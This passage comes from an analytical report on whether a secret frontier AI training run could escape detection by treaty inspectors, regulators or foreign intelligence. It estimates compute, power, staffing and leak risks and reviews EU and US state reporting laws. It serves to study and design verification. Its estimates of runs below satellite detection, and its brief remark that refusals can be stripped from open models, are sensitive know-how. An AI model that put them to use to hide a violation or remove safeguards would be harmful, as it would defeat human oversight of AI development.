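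Attempts by an outdated copy are less useful for training the current model, so Cursor updates the copies quickly, sometimes in the middle of an attempt.

RL has already worked across distant sites on a small scale. In May 2025 the startup Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RL on attempts generated by contributors' computers around the world. The model started from an existing open model and was far below frontier scale.

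### How much of training is RL

Leading laboratories usually keep their training compute secret, and public figures for RL's share vary widely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that RL took about 1.4 million chip-hours in one developer's full pipeline, or 17% of the total, excluding some data generation. At the high end, Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went to Cursor's own training on top of the Kimi model. That probably includes some further pretraining on code, so RL's share would be lower than 85%.

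For the largest companies, there is better evidence of what RL achieves than of how much compute it needs. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before RL begins, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Much of the improvement therefore came after pretraining.

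Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, reported in January that AI labs were intent on scaling up RL. Pretraining has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. RL may therefore not replace pretraining soon.

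### Why a project could become quieter

A company could generate its RL attempts in the same kind of data centre that serves its customers. Cursor trains its model inside the software its customers use, on tasks designed to resemble theirs. From outside, that work would probably look much like running a busy coding assistant. A developer that already had a pretrained model could also skip pretraining, the stage that most needs a single large, tightly connected cluster. But Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the effect of RL on decentralised training was highly uncertain, because researchers didn't yet understand RL as well as pretraining.

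The verification literature is mostly about pretraining. Scher and Thiergart focus on it and say that agreements may later have to cover inference and post-training. One of their more promising ideas is to limit the data that can enter or leave a group of chips, so that text can pass but training corrections can't. RL attempts are text, so they would pass too. But the copies of the model that generate those attempts also need its new versions, and at 100 megabits per second, a terabyte would take about 23 hours to arrive, which would leave the copies badly out of date. The limit might therefore still slow RL considerably, though nobody has shown how well it would work against a state trying to get around it.

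### What the project would still need

RL is spread out, but it still takes a lot of compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. On such a task, a model might write a million tokens in one attempt and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. That is roughly a millionth of the information per token that pretraining provides.

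RL also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's two utilisation ranges, it needs twice as many chip-hours for the same number of operations. Moving work from pretraining to RL could therefore increase the number of chips a secret project had to obtain, while making each site look more ordinary. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the resources needed are quickly putting complete frontier post-training (the stages after pretraining) out of many researchers' reach.

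RL also depends on a good pretrained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and RL, using very small models. Small budgets gave the best results when nearly all the compute went to pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Cursor found a similar dependence in a model with 30 billion parameters. It gave three versions different amounts of extra pretraining on code and then the same RL, and the versions with lower loss did better.

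A few years ago, there was strong reason to expect any serious project to need a large pretraining cluster. Now a project can download a pretrained model instead. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, built on the open model Kimi, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents and rivalled OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a lower price. A treaty could stop companies from releasing new open models, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

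Cursor is one of the most successful users of an open base, but its experience also shows the limits of this shortcut. If the 85% figure includes Moonshot's original work in the total, the free model saved only 15% of the computing. The resulting model was also specialized for programming, not a general frontier model. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says Cursor is training its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing and the chips at Colossus 2, the world's largest known AI site.

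### Smaller runs at the frontier

Kaplan's post also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers RL as well as pretraining.

That is less than a fifth of Grok 4's total. At 40% utilisation, about 29,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, with their servers drawing 37 MW. Over a year, about 7,900 could do it, drawing 10 MW, which is around the smallest load that satellites can reliably detect. A run with a lot of RL would need more chips because its utilisation would be lower.

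Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even so, the disclosure weakens the assumption that a model near the frontier needs a training run close in size to the largest on record.

Kaplan goes further, suggesting that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

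Spending figures support that qualification. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of this went to serving customers, but it also paid for the research that made the final runs efficient. A project that had to make the same discoveries itself would need far more than $140 million of computing.

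The commenter backslashN considers the disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on tracking computing power, such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Another commenter concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

However, the covert project in that scenario could already do 10²⁶ FLOP in about six days, and was slow because it lacked computing power for research. The more serious problem for Plan A is that algorithms may be improving faster than it assumes.

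Falling compute needs also affect legal thresholds. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define frontier models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects the lower threshold to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

### Matching today's models in three years

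Suppose a training run needs 100 MW today. If better methods cut the computing required threefold a year, and new chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, the power needed to reach the same ability in the same time is:

power after *t* years = 100 MW ÷ (3 × 1.6)ᵗ

The table starts with 100,000 H100-equivalents, using the rough figure of one kilowatt each.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with the newest chips |
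|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 21 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 4.3 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 0.9 MW |

After three years the project would need less than 1% of the original power. It would be far too small for satellites to detect reliably, and its 3,700 H100-equivalents would be hard to find among the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

A reasonable central estimate is that better methods cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the computing needed had halved about every eight months, or fallen 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months (5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year). This estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out what RL adds.

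Progress may have been faster in 2026. Nesov guesses that methods new that year cut compute needs by about a factor of three on their own. The sharp fall in OpenAI's loss also suggests faster progress, but loss falls when a developer uses more compute too, so it isn't a direct measure of efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent pace might not last.

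A small secret run may also benefit less than average from new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little, or even hurt, in small runs and become more valuable as runs grow. The run in the third year would use only one twenty-seventh of the original compute, so some improvements behind the threefold rate might work less well at that scale.

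The hardware rate of 1.6 looks too high. A cluster of H100s needs about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip, compared with 0.84 per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2. The chips there came two to three years after the H100, which implies that efficiency improved roughly 1.2- to 1.3-fold a year. Developers can gain more by switching to less precise number formats, although that doesn't suit every part of training.

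If hardware improved 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold, the run would need 1.7 MW after three years. If methods also improved only 1.8-fold a year, it would need about 8 MW. A project that couldn't replace its chips would gain nothing from better hardware and would need 3.7 MW even if methods improved threefold a year. The 0.9 MW estimate is therefore sensitive to the assumptions, but in all these cases a run that now needs a very conspicuous site would fit in one below 10 MW.

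The falling price of *using* AI models is a poor guide to these rates, because prices also fall through competition, better software for serving customers, and small models trained on the outputs of large ones. Composer 2.5, for example, is cheap to use, although Cursor says it improved the model partly by scaling up training.

### Competing with a moving frontier

These savings help someone trying to match a present-day model much more than someone trying to overtake the leaders. The leaders can use the same methods and chips, and they have been using the savings to do bigger runs. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year and chips improve 1.6-fold a year, the power needed to match those runs in the same time would grow about 3.1-fold a year. After three years, the 100 MW project would need about 3 GW to keep up with the largest runs, compared with 0.9 MW to match today's model.

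If Kaplan is right, the frontier might advance without such large individual runs. That would make the final run easier to hide, but a competitor would still have to keep up with the research behind it. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, by You's estimate.

The most capable models are also not always released. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on an index of ability, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A covert project that only matched the best released models would therefore still be behind the frontier.

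A treaty that halted frontier training would stop this target from moving, but a FLOP limit would still need to fall regularly to keep ruling out the same abilities.

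## Staff, informants and leaks

Better methods may let a secret project use a smaller building and less power, but it still needs people to design the model and to install and repair the chips. A foreign government needs only one of these people to talk. Even a rough location would help, since satellite analysts are much better at measuring a site than at finding it.

### How many people have to know

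Author lists give some idea of how many people it takes to develop a frontier model. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model names about 200, including some who labelled data or handled legal compliance. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000, but a secret project could presumably skip the work that many of them did.

AI companies employ more people than any one model needs. Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's British arm alone averaged 110 staff in 2025. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a job-advert tracker, counted 749 openings across the company on 21 August 2026, which suggests that OpenAI employs several thousand people.

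The table gives rough estimates for a new secret site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The number of builders is scaled down from the few thousand at Stargate Abilene, which has ten times the capacity. The number of technicians allows for about two chip failures an hour, day and night.

| Group | Rough number | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 200–1,000 | That they are training a powerful model in secret |
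| Officials, managers and security chiefs | 50–200 | The project's purpose, size and location |
| Technicians and guards | 100–300 | That the building holds AI chips |
| Builders and electricians | 300–1,000 | That the building needs unusual power and cooling |
| Suppliers, shippers and utility staff | 300–2,500 | The details of one order, delivery or connection |

By these estimates, 250 to 1,200 people would have to know the project's purpose, and roughly 1,000 to 5,000 in total would know something useful to an investigator. A state could give those who didn't know the purpose a cover story, as the Manhattan Project did with most of its workers. Technicians would recognise AI chips, but they could believe that the chips served an ordinary cloud company.

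Secretly using a known data centre involves far fewer people than building a secret one. It needs no builders, and many of the researchers might not realise that a particular run was undeclared, because training models is their normal work. The company might be able to limit the secret to a few dozen people who compare its internal records with what it tells inspectors.

### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a group of people can keep a secret. Suppose that *N* people know it, and that each has a small probability *p* of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of leaks, so the chance of exposure within *t* years is:

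chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that were exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The first was PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). With 30,000 staff and six years of secrecy, it gave a leak rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave almost the same rate. Misconduct at the FBI's forensic laboratory, which had 500 staff, gave a rate 60 times higher.

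| People | Chance of exposure in five years, low rate | Chance of exposure in five years, high rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. This fits poorly with the low leak rate used for the main results, which gives a group of 1,000 a 2% risk of exposure over five years. The high rate would support the conclusion, but that rate comes from a single case.

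A short project is even less likely to be exposed. If 300 people knew about a three-month training run in an existing data centre, the chance of exposure during the run would be between 0.03% and 1.8%.

In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes acknowledged that the formula works only when the number of people who know the secret stays constant. If the number changes, the leak rate must be integrated over time. A project that grew steadily from nobody to 1,000 people over five years would therefore have about half the risk in the table, or 1% at the low rate. The correction also removed an impossible result, in which the chance that a secret had already come out could fall as the people who knew it died. The main conclusions did not change, because they assumed a constant number. Grimes later used the corrected version in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

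The formula also oddly caps the average leak rate at one a year, however many people know, so no group can reach a 95% chance of exposure in less than three years. If the leak rate instead rose in proportion to the number of people, a project of 100,000 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within five years instead of 81%. The difference is negligible for a project of 1,000.

### Why the formula is a poor guide to espionage

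The choice of cases is a more serious problem. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) points out that nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so a leak rate based only on exposed ones may be too high. Grimes accepts this possibility but thinks other cautious assumptions outweigh it. One was to count every NSA employee, although far fewer presumably knew about PRISM. If only 300 did, the leak rate per person who knew would be a hundred times higher.

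These errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which is larger. But anyone who uses the low rate should at least count people as Grimes did, by including the whole organisation. For a secret AI project with 3,000 staff and suppliers, that gives about a 6% chance of a leak over five years.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees revealed parts of the agency's surveillance, with little effect, before Edward Snowden did so in 2013 with documents to prove it. This objection matters less when the leak reaches a foreign intelligence service, which doesn't have to convince the public and can check a tip about a secret data centre by photographing the site and tracing its power lines.

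Grimes's formula omits recruited spies. It counts insiders who expose a secret to the world, whereas a spy tells one government, which then has strong reason to keep quiet. The project's leaders may still believe their secret is safe, and the case may never enter any historical record. Intelligence services also seek out people with good access and a reason to cooperate, rather than waiting for a random employee to talk. A project of 200 people could therefore be at greater risk than one of 2,000 if the 200 included someone a rival could recruit.

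Employees of American technology companies have been accused of secretly serving foreign governments and companies. In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, the U.S. Department of Justice accused two Twitter employees of passing private information about users, including dissidents, to Saudi officials. A jury convicted one of them, Abouammo, in 2022. The department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced charges against a Google engineer accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies.

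### Two cases from 2026

In May 2026, current and former American officials told *The New York Times* that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy AI chips for the country's intelligence agencies (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*). That sum would buy servers with about 510,000 H100-equivalents at the price in the Super Micro case, or about 290,000 at Abilene's cost for a complete site. Either would be several times what Grok 4 needed.

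The officials revealed the budget, the type of chip and the reason for the request, which was that the agencies couldn't run the newest models on their classified networks. Congress hadn't yet approved the money, so the news came out before most of the chips could have been installed. A White House spokesman complained about leaks to reporters.

This is good evidence that a large AI purchase can leak early from a democratic government, but weaker evidence that a covert training project would leak. The chips were for running AI models, and some officials may have talked because they wanted the shortage fixed. The story also gave no location for the new computers. A government trying to hide a treaty violation would tell fewer people, and China's government would not need an independent legislature to approve the money.

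The other case involves a company, OpenAI, which found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on 9 October. The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, a Chinese news report, 2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026).

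Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family had been recruiting the engineer for an upcoming AI initiative, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that the engineer stole trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that in late November a judge allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objections.

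Nobody has shown that any secrets leaked. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. If the charge is true, the case suggests that an ordinary employee could get a microphone into a room where executives discuss their plans, but that the company could find it within days.

### Silence, recruitment and travel

Staff can expose a secret project by ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and suspected a bomb project. This clue is weaker in AI because leading companies already keep much of their research private, so a well-known academic who suddenly stopped publishing might just have joined one of them. The clue would be stronger under a plan such as the AI Futures Project's, which requires companies to publish almost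 all their research.

Recruitment is easier to observe. FirstIn keeps a daily record of OpenAI's job adverts, including those the company later deletes. The list includes jobs for engineers who work on power management and communication between chips, so outsiders can learn something about a company's technical problems from its hiring. A secret project would approach people privately instead of advertising, but each person who turned down an offer would know that someone was recruiting.

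Pay could also attract attention. OpenAI's British staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards. At that rate, 300 researchers would cost about £700 million a year. A government could pay less by appealing to patriotism or ordering people to take part, but its staff might then be less willing and less capable. It would also struggle to offer shares in a secret company.

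Travel restrictions are another clue, because a state protecting a secret may bar researchers from foreign conferences or take away their passports. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek had limited some employees' travel in this way. But DeepSeek was developing its models openly, so the restrictions were evidence of concern about theft or poaching, not of a hidden data centre. These signs are more useful together. If forty specialists in large-scale training stopped publishing and travelling in the same year, and several moved to a town with a new substation, an analyst would have good reason to look at the town.

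### Protecting and paying informants

Whistleblower programmes encourage insiders to report violations. In democracies, they usually combine legal protection with a safe way to report, and sometimes offer money. California's SB 53, for example, forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

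AI treaties could offer informants much larger rewards. A payment of $100 million would be about 3% of the cost of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and many times the annual pay of even a very well-paid researcher. Governments would have to check claims carefully, because a reward that large would also attract false ones. A building's location or the serial numbers of chips are much easier to verify than a claim about what someone heard in a meeting.

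Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would work against a state. Scher and Thiergart think they are likely to be effective, partly because governments have used both before. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds them relatively simple and ready to use but calls their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Rahman's ratings were high against private evaders and low against states.

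An employee who reports a company can turn to a court, a regulator or a newspaper for protection. Someone who reports an authoritarian government's secret project may have none of these, and the state can threaten relatives as well as the informant. In practice, such a person would have to contact a foreign government, which most states treat as spying. A reward is of little use to an informant who can't leave the country, so an offer would probably need to include escape and asylum for the whole family.

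Democracies have a milder version of the same problem. Laws that protect people who report their employers generally don't allow officials to give classified information to foreigners. A treaty could require each state to legalize private reports to inspectors, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers ways to protect informants from state suppression. But a government already breaking the treaty might also violate this requirement.

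Interviews could give informants some cover, because everyone would have to speak to inspectors. Suppose one employee in fifty would reveal a violation in a private conversation. If inspectors chose 100 people at random from a large workforce, they would have about an 87% chance of meeting at least one such person. That chance would be much lower if the state coached its staff, listened to the interviews or left the project's real employees off the staff list.

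### If AI agents do the research

AI agents could greatly reduce the number of researchers who know about a project, and agents don't resign, sell their story or worry about their families. If automation cut the group from 1,000 people to 100, the chance of exposure over five years under Grimes's formula would fall from 2% to 0.2% at the low rate, or from 66% to 11% at the high rate.

As a possible obstacle, Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. It would also do little to stop a state that trained its own agents or removed the refusals from an open model.

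Automation would reduce the number of researchers much more than the number of builders, guards and suppliers, who may already be most of the people with useful knowledge of a new site. Each remaining researcher would know more, since a handful of people supervising thousands of agents would see the whole project instead of one part. Recruiting one of them, or breaking into the system that records the agents' work, could expose everything.

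Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the research organisation RAND, expects AI to make human sources more valuable. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal that gives his own views, he argues that AI will make satellite analysis and other technical methods cheap enough for every major state to have, so an advantage will increasingly depend on what only people can provide. AI will also let states flood their rivals with false information. If a government hid its real phone calls among ten times as many fakes, a human source could help tell them apart. A source could also help identify fake purchase orders meant to disguise a chip cluster.

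Mulligan also thinks AI workers may have unusual reasons to cooperate. Many potential sources are conflicted about their work because of its possible dangers, and some may care more about those dangers than about which country wins. A secret project to build superintelligence would presumably worry such people more than an ordinary job at an AI company.

AI will make it harder for intelligence officers to meet informants. Mulligan describes security services using cameras, small drones and facial recognition to follow suspected intelligence officers and identify everyone they pass. OpenAI says it used its own models to trace the origin of a recording device in its conference room. An authoritarian state could use such tools to monitor everyone on a secret project, especially a small one.

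Mulligan concedes that human intelligence becomes less valuable overall when fewer people have access to secrets, even if each remaining source is worth more. His article argues for what intelligence services should do and is not evidence that they have sources inside AI projects. Automation seems likely to reduce accidental leaks and public whistleblowing more than deliberate espionage, since a rival needs only one well-placed source. Hidden use of an existing data centre involves no builders who could talk, so that source might be one of only a few dozen people.

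## Hiding from a domestic regulator and hiding from foreign intelligence

An employee who wants to expose a secret training run can go to the authorities at home or to a foreign government. A domestic government has legal powers over the company, but its investigators usually can't use them until they suspect something, and much of what regulators know about AI training comes from the companies' own reports. A foreign intelligence service lacks those powers, and the people who help it risk prison, but it can start looking without a legal reason and doesn't rely on the company to tell the truth.

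### What companies have to report

Four laws now use training compute to decide which developers must report to a government. The last row of the table lists an American rule that never took effect.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What the developer has to provide | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notice of the model, sometimes before training ends | Fines possible since August 2026 |
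| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public report on release; summaries of risks from internal use | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus registration of the company | From January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | From January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Rule proposed under US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Quarterly reports on training and large clusters, including plans | Abandoned |

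*Article 52* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or once the developer knows that it will. The official reasoning, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, is that companies set aside the chips well in advance and can foresee passing the threshold. The developer may therefore have to give notice before training is complete, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025).

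This duty applies to models that a company intends to place on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes even a model that a company uses only internally, if the use is essential to a service it sells or affects people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* points out. A company that trained a model purely for its own research could therefore argue that it did not have to notify the Commission.

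California's law mostly covers what happens after training. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model above the threshold. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The reporting sections don't require a company to report the start or end of a training run.

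New York's RAISE Act adds a register of large developers. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The State Senate's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbids large developers to develop or run a frontier model in the state until they file a statement listing the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The bill doesn't mention training runs, but the office in charge may ask for more information, so it could add a question about training without a new law.

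The federal government once planned to ask companies directly about their large models and computing clusters. Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024) reports that a first survey went out in January 2024 and that the later proposal covered companies' plans as well as their past activity. Under that proposal, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on models above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, including their plans for the next six months. At 16-bit precision, such a cluster would have about 100,000 H100s. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025, and the three state laws haven't replaced it.

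### Whether anyone would notice an unreported run

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is too small to detect reliably from space. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s could finish it in 100 days, and their servers would draw less than 4 MW. The European Commission would therefore have to learn of the run from people or documents. It can demand technical records, including how much computing and energy a model took, and it can classify an unreported model if it "becomes aware" of it. But these powers are of little use until the Commission suspects that the model exists. It is fairly likely to suspect this after a release, when users can see how capable the model is, and much less likely to do so before.

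In California, an unreported run would probably go unnoticed unless an employee disclosed it. The emergency office receives reports, but the law doesn't require it to search for unreported training. A company that hid a run might violate the ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the ban couldn't be enforced until someone discovered that the statement was false.

The legislature seems to have recognised part of this problem. It told the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. The present threshold is hard for outsiders to verify because they can usually only estimate a model's training compute.

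The revenue threshold leaves out some developers who could do a very large training run. Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford before it had sold anything. Such a company would have to report serious accidents, and publish a report if it released the model, but it wouldn't have to send California quarterly summaries. A large company couldn't avoid the summaries by setting up a small subsidiary, because the laws count the combined revenue of affiliated companies.

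New York is still hiring the people who will enforce its law. Its AI oversight office named its first full-time employee, a deputy director, on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The penalties are small compared with the cost of training. A company that fails to register pays $1,000 a day, and the fine for a first failure to send a required document is at most $1 million, or 0.7% of that $140 million.

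Frontier AI safety reports filed in one state may also not reach regulators in others. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states share them through a platform financial regulators already use. The White House wants fewer state rules, and a December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

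Illinois comes closest to sending an inspector. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that it was the first state to require independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the audit checks the company's internal controls and whether it obeys the Act. An earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets the auditor see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of what the company published, but the company may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, though it can't make the payment depend on the result.

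An auditor might learn of a secret run from a budget or a conversation with staff. But if the company had left the run out of its records, the auditor would need to compare the chips' total working time with the declared jobs, as a treaty inspector would, and the bill doesn't require that comparison.

Once a government has a suspect, subpoenas, search warrants and testimony under oath could probably settle whether that company had trained a particular model. Getting to that point is harder. In the Megaspeed case, two years passed between the first official concerns and a confirmed criminal investigation.

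The warning signs are also spread across different government offices. A utility regulator may know about the power supply, a county about the building permit and a customs service about the chips, but none of the existing reporting requirements gets that information to the people who oversee AI. Rules about buildings are easier to enforce because construction is hard to hide. In July 2026 New York's governor ordered a year-long halt to the construction of large data centres, and violations of that order could be seen from the road.

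### Models that only their developers have seen

A company can keep a model secret without breaking any law. Developers often use new models internally before releasing them, and never release some. Governments know who these companies are and roughly where their chips are, but may not know what the chips have trained. In October 2026 OpenAI revealed an unreleased model by publishing mathematics the model had produced. Anthropic also disclosed that its strongest internal model in November scored higher than its best released one.

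Neither disclosure proves that governments were unaware of both companies' internal models. California may have received summaries about them without the public knowing, since the law keeps those summaries out of public records. Companies also brief officials voluntarily. The Washington Times (2025) reports that OpenAI spoke to senior American officials, including some on the National Security Council, before it released its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem step by step before answering).

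But in a voluntary briefing, a company tells officials only what it wants them to know, and the required summaries have gaps. A developer has to summarise only the assessments of internal use that it makes, so a finished model that nobody has started using may not appear. In California, the developer can also choose how often to report, whereas in New York the office has to agree to any schedule other than every three months.

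An investigator who discovers an undisclosed model may therefore have found nothing unusual. To show wrongdoing, they would have to prove that the developer had a duty to report the model. That duty could depend on the total compute, the company's revenue and its plans for the model.

### What a foreign service can do without permission

A foreign intelligence service can ignore those legal definitions, but it has fewer ways than a domestic regulator to detect a training run. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods of checking an AI agreement by whose cooperation they need. The last column applies their grouping to the hardest case, a secret training run in a known data centre.

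| Whose cooperation | Methods | Use against a secret run in a known data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Satellites, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | Little, except from an insider or very detailed power data |
| The suspected state's | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Potentially good, if inspectors can see reliable records of what the chips did |
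| Chip-making countries' | Chips that report their location or forbidden uses | Potentially good, but existing chips lack the features |

Without a treaty, a foreign intelligence service has only the five methods in the top row, and most of them depend on someone's help. A whistleblower has to come forward. Wasil and colleagues expect a watcher to get another country's grid data through espionage or to measure activity on the grid itself. Customs and bank records show a government what passed through its own ports and banks, or those of its allies. Satellites are the main method a state can use alone, and they reveal buildings rather than training runs.

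The list of ten doesn't include hacking or intercepting messages as separate methods, although an intelligence service would presumably try both. These would be especially useful against hidden use, since a company's internal messages could describe a training run that satellites can't detect. Wasil and colleagues accept that the methods in the top row are poor at detecting software violations and at overcoming determined concealment.

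A treaty would add inspections. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request an inspection at short notice. The nuclear test ban treaty, which isn't yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. Most inspections of declared sites wouldn't help find a hidden AI facility, but a right to search an area would let inspectors follow up a vague tip. For declared chips, inspectors could use the same kind of numbered seals that nuclear inspectors use to show whether anyone has opened a container.

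Chips that report on their own use have a commercial precedent. Nvidia once sold graphics chips that could detect when their owners were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Recognising forbidden AI training would be harder, because permitted training uses much the same arithmetic. A state might also alter the software on chips it controlled.

A domestic government could use any of these methods without anyone's consent, because it could order inspections and set rules for chips by law. The state laws use few of them. California's and Illinois's laws protect whistleblowers, and the audit in Illinois's law resembles a limited inspection of the developer.

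### What rivals have actually seen

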